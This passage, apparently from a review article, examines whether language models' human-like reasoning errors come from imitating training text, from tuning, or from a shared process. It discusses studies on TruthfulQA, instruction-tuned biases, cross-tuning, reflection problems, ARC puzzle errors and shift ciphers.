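These checks don't remove the effect of words that occur together. To estimate that effect, Misra and colleagues ran their first test on a table of sequences of up to five words. The table matched people's ratings less well than any of the neural networks, but some of the smaller networks did little better. Much of the modest match in that test could therefore come from remembered phrases. The table can't explain the induction results, because those sentences were too long for it to connect "robins" with "birds".

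Invented properties rule out another kind of copying, because nobody has written about which birds can dax. But the models still learnt about robins and birds from people. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) removed this influence by inventing the categories too. They made up eight things with names such as "bisder" and "ruper" and arranged them in a tree, so that closer relatives shared more invented properties. They then added sentences that stated these properties, but never named the categories, to the ordinary training text of partly trained models.

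Another property appeared in training with only one thing, such as bisder. For bisder's closest relative, the trained models gave this property a higher probability than properties that had appeared only with more distant things. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. A program could also reconstruct the whole tree from the activations of one model, and nearly all of it from those of another. The models could not have copied any human judgement about these categories, so shared properties are enough to produce the basic pattern of induction. People may learn from shared properties too, which fits the shared-problem explanation.

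Imitation may still partly explain these results, because the models had already been trained on a great deal of human writing and may have learnt from it a general tendency to extend properties to similar things. Models with more of this earlier training generally showed stronger induction. Larger models, given the same new sentences, showed weaker induction, perhaps because they memorised the individual facts faster.

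The experiment also did not directly test typicality, because the tree was symmetrical and no member was a better example of its category than another. A new version could test it by including one invented creature that shares most of its category's properties and another that shares only a few, and mentioning both equally often. If models generalised more readily from the first creature, neither word frequency nor human judgements about those creatures could explain the difference.

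## Whether the biases come from training text or later tuning

Before training, a language model's weights are random numbers, so any human-like error has to come from the network's design, its training text or its later tuning. Text could produce such an error by three routes:

- Remembered questions: the test question and its usual answer were in the text. Textbooks have printed the disease problem for decades, often with the percentages.
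- Copied mistakes: people's mistaken statements were in the text, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.
- Learned tendencies: the statistics of language lead a learner to the bias although nobody wrote the error down. Belief bias could arise in this way, since most conclusions that people write are true.

The routes lead to different predictions:

| Route | New questions | Edited training text | Later tuning |
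|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered questions | The error fades when the wording, numbers or topic change | It disappears along with the question and discussions of it | Changes how readily the model gives the remembered answer |
| Copied mistakes | It survives rewording, but only on subjects where people have written the mistake | It disappears along with the mistaken statements | Rewards for true answers reduce it, and examples of the mistake increase it |
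| Learned tendencies | It appears even with invented words | It survives the removal of every example, but not a change in the underlying statistics | Can expose or hide it without any examples of it |

If many writers accept weak arguments for believable conclusions, a model may learn the habit from their writing and apply it to new arguments. Testing a model on new questions therefore rules out that it remembers the questions, but not that it learned the bias by imitating human writing.

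Testing a model on invented scenarios may not rule out the influence of psychology textbooks. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for the framing effect. When the prompt did not name the effect, the model almost always chose the sure option, whether the outcomes were worded as gains or losses. When the prompt named it, the model chose the sure option in the classic textbook scenario 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording, a gap of 62 points. The gap was 79 points in invented scenarios unrelated to medicine. If the model were only recalling the textbook percentages, the gap should have been larger in the textbook scenario. But the model may have learnt from descriptions of such experiments that choices are supposed to differ between the wordings, which would apply to new scenarios too.

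### Falsehoods that people write down

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives the clearest examples of copied mistakes. It defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is a likely continuation according to the training text. Other false answers are failures of learning, as when GPT-3 gave 14812 for 1241 × 123 instead of 152,643. A model that learns its training text better should make fewer such failures but produce more imitative falsehoods.

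TruthfulQA contains 817 questions on 38 subjects, including health, law and superstition. The best version of GPT-3 avoided false statements on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass.

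The researchers had chosen many of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently got right, so its errors might have come from odd phrasing rather than from misconceptions in its training text. Three checks count against this explanation. In another family of models, which played no part in the selection, larger models were also less truthful than smaller ones. Rewording the questions hardly changed the scores. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

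A model can copy human text without making the same errors people make. Many people who write about seven years of bad luck from breaking a mirror do not believe in it. GPT-3 also claimed that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Lin and colleagues did not measure how often people give each false answer, so their results cannot show whether the models' error pattern matches people's.

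These scores are now out of date. Several models released soon afterwards did better, including one that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, though they still scored well below the person. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that the benchmark shows evidence of contamination, meaning its questions have probably entered training data. A model may now score well by remembering the right answers to these questions while still repeating other misconceptions.

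### Biases that grow after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with instruction-tuned versions on belief bias and two biases in choice, and found that the tuned versions were mostly more biased. One of the choice biases was the certainty effect, which also appeared in Tversky and Kahneman's $30 and $45 gambles. People tend to prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but not a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000.

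The bias score for the certainty effect is the share of answers choosing the $3,000 when it is certain, minus the share choosing it when it is not. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the bias is in the same direction as in humans. The belief-bias scores use a similar subtraction.

| Base model → tuned version | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
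|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 → text-davinci-003 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.65 |
| T5 → Flan-T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B → Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

The increase in the certainty effect for T5 was not statistically significant. The certainty effect is easier to interpret than the belief-bias scores, because the paper is inconsistent about which arguments those scores compare.

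The other choice bias was the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior third product draws people towards the product that beats it. Flan-T5's score was higher than T5's when the decoy favoured the cheaper product, but lower when it favoured the more expensive one.

Tuning could have created these biases or only made them visible. Base GPT-3 almost always chose the last product on the list, so a decoy could hardly influence its choice. A bias score near 0 may therefore mean that a model cannot do the task, rather than that it is unbiased.

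When Itzhak and colleagues put a few examples of the question format before each problem, the Mistral base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's score without examples. The examples were everyday choices, such as between a white and a black shirt, and contained no gambles, so the base model seems to have had the tendency already. But the other base models still had low scores with such examples, so this explanation may not apply to them.

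### Swapping the tuning data

The next step was to vary the pretrained model and the tuning data separately, which Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets. OLMo's developers had used Tulu-2, which consists largely of conversations, while T5 had been tuned on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The experiment went as follows:

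1. The researchers tuned each model on its usual dataset three times, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of the weights that tuning adds.
2. They swapped the datasets, so that OLMo learnt from Flan and T5 from Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. They call this cross-tuning.
3. They measured 32 biases in every tuned model. Thirty came from the collection by Malberg and colleagues, and the others were the certainty effect and belief bias.
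4. They treated each model's 32 scores as its bias profile and tested whether the profiles grouped better by pretrained model or by tuning data.

The seed alone sometimes made a large difference. Three OLMo models tuned on the same data with different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. A researcher with only one of these models could have reported a bias in either direction. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than general-knowledge test scores did.

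Bias profiles followed the pretrained model more than the tuning data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when models are much more similar to their own group than to the other one, and close to 0 when the groups overlap. It was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretrained model, 0.028 when they grouped them by tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Some biases show the pattern clearly, while others do not. These are averages over three seeds:

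| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Favouring one's own group | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Even the best grouping was weak, since 0.104 is close to 0. Across all 32 biases, the published average correlation is about 0.4 between profiles with the same pretrained model, 0.3 between those with the same tuning data, and 0.25 between those with neither in common. These averages also show that the pretrained model matters more than the tuning data but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

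The experiment may also understate the influence of tuning. To save computing time, Itzhak and colleagues adjusted a relatively small set of added weights, using only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. The original Flan-T5, which was fully tuned, scored 0.50 for belief bias and 0.90 for favouring its own group, while their versions averaged 0.10 and 0.19. However, they also tested six fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral made by other teams, and these also clustered by pretrained model.

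OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, so the grouping of biases by pretrained model does not show that the text is responsible. Testing that would require two models with the same architecture, pretrained on different text.

### Errors that models share with one another

Models from different companies also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

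These correlations look like strong evidence of a shared bias, but the calculation inflates them because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose that two forecasters guess independently, their guesses have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and half the events happen. The variance of the outcomes is then 0.25 and the variance of each forecaster's guesses is 0.0625, so their errors correlate at:

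0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80

The three models did better than guessing, so this is not an exact baseline for them. But it shows that a correlation near 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean forecasters think alike. A better test would correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not.

All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests three possible reasons for their similarity: training on much of the same internet text, tuning on similar human feedback, and the same basic network design. The study could not separate these explanations.

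Spiro also argues that the models inherited their biases from people, but the correlation offered as evidence is too uncertain to establish where the biases came from. Before ChatGPT's release, forecasters on Metaculus tended to overestimate events in the same subject areas as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. This correlation rests on only five subject areas, and it fell to −0.28 for questions resolved after the release.

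### Removing sentences from the training text

The most direct way to test whether training text causes an error is to change the text and train a new model. Researchers have mostly done this with grammar. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) explains the main distinction between direct evidence for a construction (a sentence that contains it) and indirect evidence (a sentence from which a learner has to infer that the construction is acceptable).

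In filtered-corpus training, researchers remove the direct evidence for a grammatical pattern from the training text and see what the model can still learn. For example, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes removing every sentence in which a prepositional phrase modifies the subject, as in "the key to the cabinets". Such filtering had little effect on the models' judgements of which sentences are grammatical. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days" in a collection of about 100 million words or word pieces, comparable to what a child might encounter. Only 2,448 of the collection's 11.5 million utterances contained these phrases.

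In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to find which sentences models learn from when direct evidence is missing. They trained small models on Wikipedia and tested them on 15 grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". They estimated how much giving each training sentence more weight would strengthen the model's preference for the grammatical sentence in each pair. They then set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, and retrained the models from scratch.

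Removing these sentences reduced accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon and in all five models tested. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. The influential sentences often contained part of the structure being tested, but they shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than the random ones did. A model can therefore learn a preference from sentences that do not contain the construction, as the learned-tendency route requires. However, Dai and colleagues cite other studies in which models learnt little from indirect evidence or failed to generalise at all.

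These experiments test correct judgements, but researchers could use the same method to study errors. They could train a model on text without any subjects like "the key to the cabinets" and test whether it still favours "are" after that phrase. If it did, it could not have copied the error from such sentences.

Timkey and colleagues found both agreement attraction and small garden-path effects in models trained on about 100 million words, much less text than usual. These human-like errors therefore do not require a vast training collection, but the smaller collections could still contain people's agreement errors. The evidence about belief bias and framing is less direct, because Lampinen and colleagues, like Chandramouli and Gernand, changed the questions rather than the training text.

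Models trained only on old text could help fill this gap. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model about half the size of Talkie. Neither model's training text should include Wason's card task, from the 1960s, or the disease problem, from 1981. If such a model made the usual errors on these tasks, it could not have remembered the questions or learnt the expected results. It could still have copied the errors from its training text, since people wrote down mistakes in reasoning long before 1913.

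Yakura and colleagues used Talkie to study how people see the past, not to test the model for human errors. Researchers who run such tests will also have to check the tuning data, because replies written by a modern model could reintroduce later knowledge. For this reason, TypewriterLM's developers took their examples directly from historical documents.

### What an origin in pretraining leaves open

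Cross-tuning suggests that much of a model's bias profile comes from pretraining. It does not show whether the model imitates people or has learnt a process that produces the same errors, because either could happen during pretraining. GPT-3 probably learnt about seven years of bad luck from people who had written it down. The models that Sobotka and colleagues trained on invented creatures extended properties from one creature to another without any human judgements about those creatures to copy. Both behaviours came from learning to predict text, so cross-tuning could not tell them apart.

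## Errors that reasoning removes and errors people do not make

Training can also remove a human-like error, as it did with reflection problems, which psychologists write so that a wrong answer comes to mind first. For example, if the number of bats in a cave doubles every day and they fill the cave after 60 days, when was it half full? Many people say after 30 days, but the answer is 59, because the last doubling fills the other half.

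In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 150 new problems of this kind and gave them to people and ten OpenAI models. They counted the tempting wrong answer separately from other wrong answers.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
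| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting answer, because they mostly failed to parse the question. That answer became more common as models grew, and the largest versions of GPT-3 gave it more often than people did. It then almost disappeared in ChatGPT.

The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, but this explains only part of the change. When the researchers told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer, it still gave the right answer 88% of the time and the tempting one 10% of the time. It may have learnt the pattern such problems follow. GPT-3-davinci-003 learnt one type from two solved examples, rising from 2% to 92% correct. Problems of this type can be solved by repeating the duration given in the question. For example, if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, two machines also take five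 minutes to make two widgets.

*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) shows how a learnt solution can go wrong. It changed problems about people working together into problems about people walking together, where the distance doesn't depend on the number of people. The new problems were easier for humans, but the models' accuracy fell. In 52.8% of their wrong answers, the models used the number of people in the calculation, as the original problems required. The stronger models that have since replaced them may not make this mistake.

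Written reasoning can also replace a human-like error with another kind of error. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, the share of tempting but wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%. Correct answers rose by 23 percentage points, but other wrong answers rose by 28.

The same study tested models on 50 questions like the one about Moses and the ark, and counted an error as an illusion only if the model knew the fact it had overlooked. GPT-3-davinci-003 still fell for 72% of the questions, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

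Reasoning does not always remove a bias completely. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* examines nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. More reasoning reduced the strongest models' sensitivity to nudges, but only to about the human level. In one setting, GPT-5 also cost nearly 30 times as much to run with low reasoning effort as with minimal effort.

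### Human time and model tokens

If reasoning models deliberate as people do, they should use more tokens on problems that take people longer. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda and colleagues, 2025) reported this result, and *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the figures for DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between the model's token counts and human response times averaged 0.57 across problems within a task and was 0.97 across task averages, though there were only seven tasks.

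Models' token counts may match human response times because long questions take people longer to read and perhaps also lead models to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this with problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Question length correlated with human response time at 0.67, but gpt-oss-120B's token counts still clearly tracked human times after the researchers controlled for length. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that token counts and human times also rose together in content-moderation decisions.

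The match does not extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between reasoning models and people on 50 items with made-up words, although OpenAI's o4-mini tended to use more tokens on the items that took people longer.

Even a strong match is weak evidence of which process a model uses, because any step-by-step method takes longer on a problem that needs more steps. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, both slow down as a list gets longer. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues defend the match as a finding about the demands of the problems and not about a shared algorithm, which makes theirs a shared-problem explanation.

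Imitation is a less likely explanation, judging by another experiment Hu and Wang describe. A reasoning model learns partly by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers. Developers can then train a second, often smaller, model to copy its written reasoning. The copies still wrote long chains of steps, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the originals. Copying the form of reasoning was not enough to preserve the match, although the copies may also have been less capable.

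Hu and Wang varied the reasoning-effort setting on two gpt-oss models and found that the match with human times stayed almost the same. However, the setting hardly changed how many tokens the models wrote, and on arithmetic it made practically no difference, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the models actually reasoned more or less.

### Wrong answers as small programs

The effort setting made a large difference to gpt-oss-120B on harder problems. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles from ARC, a collection of coloured-grid tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change that follows a hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

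In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Because people fill in the whole grid themselves, their wrong answers can show what rule they had in mind.

The researchers automated this kind of diagnosis:

1. They started with a program that carries out the correct rule, in a programming language made for these puzzles.
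2. They gave a language model the program and one wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. It made 15 attempts, with limits of two, four and eight lines.
3. They removed any lines that no longer affected the result.
4. They ran each edited program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two wrong cells in larger grids.

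The human answers came from an existing collection with over 1,700 participants. After the researchers excluded likely slips and copied grids, the search reproduced 49% of the wrong attempts. On the half of the puzzles that had human-written programs, the search reproduced 52.5%, while trying every possible change to a single line reproduced only 26%. Many mistakes are therefore close to the correct rule, at least when written in this programming language. The search probably missed many mistakes that make the rule more complicated, because it could change lines but not add them.

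On the puzzles with human-written programs, the programs for human errors were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. The method favours short programs, since removing unused lines never makes a program longer. As a control, the researchers ran the same search on correct answers, and those programs were 5.2% shorter. They attribute the remaining 13.9 percentage points to people's preference for simpler rules.

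That figure may be too high because the control requires no real change to the original program, which already produces the correct answer. Producing a wrong answer always requires a change, and almost any change can leave other lines unused. A stricter control would use wrong answers from rules known to be as long as the correct one.

The same weakness affects every model result, so comparisons between models are safer. LeGris and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B and three effort settings of gpt-oss-120B:

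| Model and effort | Puzzles solved | Wrong answers reproduced | Error programs shorter than control by | Errors from using the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, low | 25% | 63% | 29% | 43% |
| gpt-oss-120B, medium | 51% | 59% | 23% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high | 72% | 54% | 19% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51% | 12% | 64% |

The last two columns cover 56 puzzles on which people and all four configurations made mistakes. With more effort, gpt-oss-120B simplified less, and more of its errors came from using the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of how common it is. This was the most frequent kind of human error too, at 45% of those the search reproduced.

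LeGris and colleagues see signs of satisficing, which means settling for something good enough instead of searching for the best. About 21% of the human errors that the search reproduced came from programs that fitted only some of the examples. On the puzzles with human-written programs, 41% of these partial fits matched only the first example or first few, while 17% matched only the last. People may check the examples in order and stop too soon.

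Only gpt-oss-120B at high effort showed the order effect, with 36% for the first examples and 22% for the last. The effect could also arise because designers put simpler examples first, which an incomplete rule fits more easily, but we would then expect it in every model. The order effect is a more promising signature than simplification, which almost any limited search would produce.

### Failing on different puzzles

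People and models made similar kinds of errors, but mostly on different puzzles. Their success rates on individual puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the model configurations correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. As with kappa, the correlation between people and models should be judged against how well two groups of people agree.

Part of the difference may come from how the puzzles were presented. People saw coloured grids, but gpt-oss-120B accepts only text, so it had to work out from symbols which cells were next to each other. A puzzle that depends on noticing a shape could be easy for people and hard for the model, even if both search for a rule in the same way once they notice the shape.

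The researchers also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by the operations the edits had added or removed. A classifier's score was the chance that it would rank a random model error as more model-like than a random human error on the same puzzle. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69, where guessing would give 0.5. Added arithmetic appeared in 10–16% of model errors and about 5% of human errors. People more often skipped a single step of drawing or recolouring than models did.

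For Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120B at high effort, the scores were only 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably above chance. This is compatible with Studdiford and Lupyan's finding that the most accurate models matched people less closely, because that finding was about answers to individual problems. A model can fail on different puzzles from people and still misunderstand the rule in a similar way when it fails.

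### Word problems and carrying digits

Opedal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, compared models with children on arithmetic word problems. They divided the work into understanding the text, planning the solution and calculating the answer, and tested one known difficulty at each step:

- Understanding: "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" is harder than "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" when the question is how many Bob has, because "more" suggests adding.
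- Planning: comparing Alice's apples with Bob's is harder than working out how many Alice has left after giving some away, even when the sum is the same.
- Calculating: 22 − 3 is harder than 25 − 3, because it requires borrowing from the tens. Psychologists call this difficulty the carry effect, in addition as well as subtraction.

The researchers wrote 500 pairs of new problems for each test. This table shows the accuracy of three models when they wrote out their reasoning, with the version that is easier for children first.

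| Model | Understanding | Planning | Calculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 67% / 29% | 79% / 48% | 74% / 79% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 85% / 72% | 98% / 84% | 97% / 95% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% / 72% | 99% / 91% | 99.6% / 99.6% |

Almost all the models had the same difficulties with understanding and planning as the children. Written reasoning often widened these gaps, although it reduced the content effect in syllogisms. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the gap in understanding grew from 3 to 28 points as its accuracy improved.

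Opedal and colleagues found no general carry effect, but several models were right more than 95% of the time on this test, which left little room for a difference in accuracy. Four smaller Llama 2 models were 5 to 7 points less accurate on problems with a carry when they answered directly. These gaps disappeared or reversed when the models wrote out their reasoning, so writing may have removed a small carry effect.

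Hu and Wang found that gpt-oss-120B, a newer model, wrote more tokens before answering sums with a carry than sums without one when the numbers were in digits. This held at all three effort settings, and people also took longer over the sums with a carry. When the numbers were in words, carrying made no clear difference to people's times or the models' token counts. The parallel is quite specific, but a carry adds a step to write down, whatever process produces the answer.

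In people, part of the carry effect comes from limited working memory, because they have to remember one digit while working on the next column. A model that has written the digit down can read it again. Opedal and colleagues think the other two biases most likely come from training text. In three public collections of word problems, they found 15 comparisons whose wording suggested the right operation and only 3 whose wording suggested the wrong one. Problems about giving or receiving things outnumbered comparisons 260 to 18.

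### Answers that are too probable

Some errors result from training a system to predict text, whether or not people also make them. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports tests for such errors in tasks where the probability of the text should not matter. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely one.

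Bayes' rule explains why this could happen:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right measures how well an answer fits the code. For a system that decoded perfectly, this term would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second term would make no difference. But a model's decoding is uncertain. In one test, the correct answer was that names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose that the first term is 20 times as large for "chanted", but that the sentence with "changed" is 100 times as probable in ordinary text. The product is then 5 times as large for "changed".

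People make similar mistakes when they read what they expect instead of what is on the page, which is why proofreaders miss misprints. GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers correctly at least half the time for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common in online text, but less than 3% of the time for any other shift. This pattern looks less human, since a person who can count back 13 letters can presumably count back 12.

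The same researchers repeated some of the tests on an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model did much better on uncommon tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens when the answer was improbable.

Token counts showed a difficulty that was barely visible in accuracy. o1-preview made acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words (100% and 99.9%), but it used far more tokens for the second letters, which is the rarer task. More capable reasoning models have since replaced it, and they may no longer make these errors, even if the rarer tasks still take them longer.

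### What a mismatch rules out

If people and models used the same process for every task, their errors should match on ciphers as well as on syllogisms. A clear mismatch on either counts against that claim. But GPT-4's failure on a cipher with a shift of 12 is almost no evidence about how it judges whether an argument is valid, so it could still use the same process as people for that task.

Even within one task, a model might understand a word problem much as a child does and then calculate the answer differently. Opedal and colleagues accept that models might understand and plan as children do, but they think training text more plausibly explains the biases in those steps.

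A mismatch can also come from different limits on the same process. Someone who subtracts column by column will make fewer carrying mistakes on paper than in their head, even using the same procedure. Researchers could test for this by comparing people and models when both write down every step, and again when neither does. If carrying made problems harder for both groups only when they could not write, memory would explain the mismatch. If carrying still made problems harder for people on paper, but not for equally accurate models, that would be better evidence that people and models calculate in different ways.

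## The case for and against a shared process

Some of the errors that people and models share occur on problems written for the experiment, and the match holds from problem to problem. Studdiford and Lupyan offer the boldest explanation: people and models make similar errors because they think in similar ways. In their view, any neural network solves problems by matching a situation to familiar patterns, whether it consists of brain cells or of numbers in a computer. Both kinds of network learn by adjusting many connections, so with similar experience they may arrive at similar solutions that have the same weak points.

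The best evidence for a shared process is that people and models find the same individual problems easy or hard. Both find compass directions easier with cities than with paintings, and an empty teapot misleads both more than an empty jar does. These patterns are hard to explain unless people and models treat the problems in a similar way.

People also make such mistakes about rules they know. Nearly everyone can explain how to tell even numbers from odd ones, but Studdiford and Lupyan cite a 2013 study by Lupyan in which people often mistook 798 for odd. Many who answered correctly still called it "less even" than 400. Someone who only checked the last digit would have no reason to treat the two numbers differently.

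### Does a matching error prove anything?

In its simplest form, the argument for a shared process goes like this:

1. If people and models use the same process, they will make the same errors.
2. They make the same errors.
3. Therefore, they use the same process.

The argument is invalid because it affirms the consequent. A wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a pipe may have burst. Similarly, copying or a common difficulty could produce the matching errors without a shared process.

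A proponent of a shared process can reply that the match was meant as evidence, not proof. Scientists regularly support a theory by showing that its predictions come true. The strength of that support depends on the likelihood ratio, so even a match that a shared process makes only fairly probable can be good evidence if the other explanations make it much less probable.

This reply works only if the rival explanations are specific enough to predict something, and it leaves out explanations nobody has thought of. The three explanations can also overlap. People and models might share a process because they learnt to solve the same problem.

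### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision, proposed describing any information-processing system, such as a clock, at three levels. ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, compared a language model and a person to a digital and an analogue clock, which show the same time but work differently inside.

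| Level | What it describes | Analogue clock | Digital clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | The task | Show the time | Show the time |
| Algorithmic | The steps and the form of the information | Gears turn hands, whose angles stand for the time | A counter adds up pulses and converts the total to digits |
| Implementational | The physical parts | Wheels and a spring | A crystal and circuits |

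When summer time begins, simple digital and analogue clocks both become wrong by an hour. We can't learn how they work from this shared error, because it occurs only because neither clock receives a signal about the change. An 8 that looks like a 6 is more informative, because it appears when one segment of a digital display fails, and an analogue clock has no segments.

The shared-process explanation requires models and people to match at the algorithmic level, whereas the shared-problem explanation requires a match only at the computational level. If models only imitate people, they may differ from them even at that level. In judging a syllogism, for example, a person would be deciding whether the conclusion follows, while the model would be predicting what someone would write. Nobody in this debate claims that brains and computer chips have the same physical parts.

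The algorithmic level can be described coarsely or finely, which is a problem for Studdiford and Lupyan's claim. Quicksort and mergesort are the same process if they are described only as dividing a list and sorting the parts. "Pattern matching" is also a broad description, especially since Studdiford and Lupyan allow the patterns to be more or less abstract. The broader the description, the more easily two systems can share it, and the less we learn about either system from the match. Switching off attention heads made their claim more precise, but only for models.

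### Different limits should produce different errors

Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that three limits shape human intelligence. People have little time to learn, since a lifetime is less than a million hours. Each person has one brain with a fixed capacity. People also cannot copy what they know directly into someone else's head. Griffiths uses these limits to explain why people learn from a few examples, divide big problems into small ones, and teach each other.

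The Rubik's cube is an example of the effect of such a limit. A computer with an enormous stored table can solve the cube from any position in 20 moves or fewer. The fastest people use methods that take about 50 moves, but these can be explained in a short booklet and go through manageable stages, such as completing one side.

Machines need not have the same limits as people. GPT-3 learnt from more than 400 billion tokens of text, which Griffiths compares to over 5,000 years of continuous speech. Developers can give a system more computing power, or copy what one system has learnt into another.

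Griffiths's account suggests that models should share only some human errors. Errors that come from the task or from the statistics of the world should appear in both people and models. Models should not make errors that come from human limits they lack, but their own limits should cause errors that people don't make. Several results fit this pattern. People and models both favour believable conclusions, which are usually true. Carrying digits is hard for people who have to remember them, but generally not for models that write them down. Models sometimes misjudge which numbers are close together because the numbers share digits.

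Such an explanation is easy to fit to known results, because researchers can nearly always find a pressure that both systems face when they make the same error, and a limit that only one of them has when they don't. They can test the explanation by predicting what will happen when they change a limit. Timkey and Linzen restricted a model to one retrieval per word, and it showed human-like interference between nouns. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen restricted how many interpretations a model could keep open, but its garden-path effects remained far smaller than those in people.

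This explanation can also be difficult to separate from imitation. Models learn from text written by people with limited memories, so a model with an excellent memory could still pick up their habits.

### Predicting mistakes

The case for imitation starts from what training rewards. Suppose that 70% of the people who answer some question in the training text give the same wrong answer, and the other 30% give the right one. A model that learns these proportions will have an average surprisal of:

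0.7 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.3) = 0.88 bits

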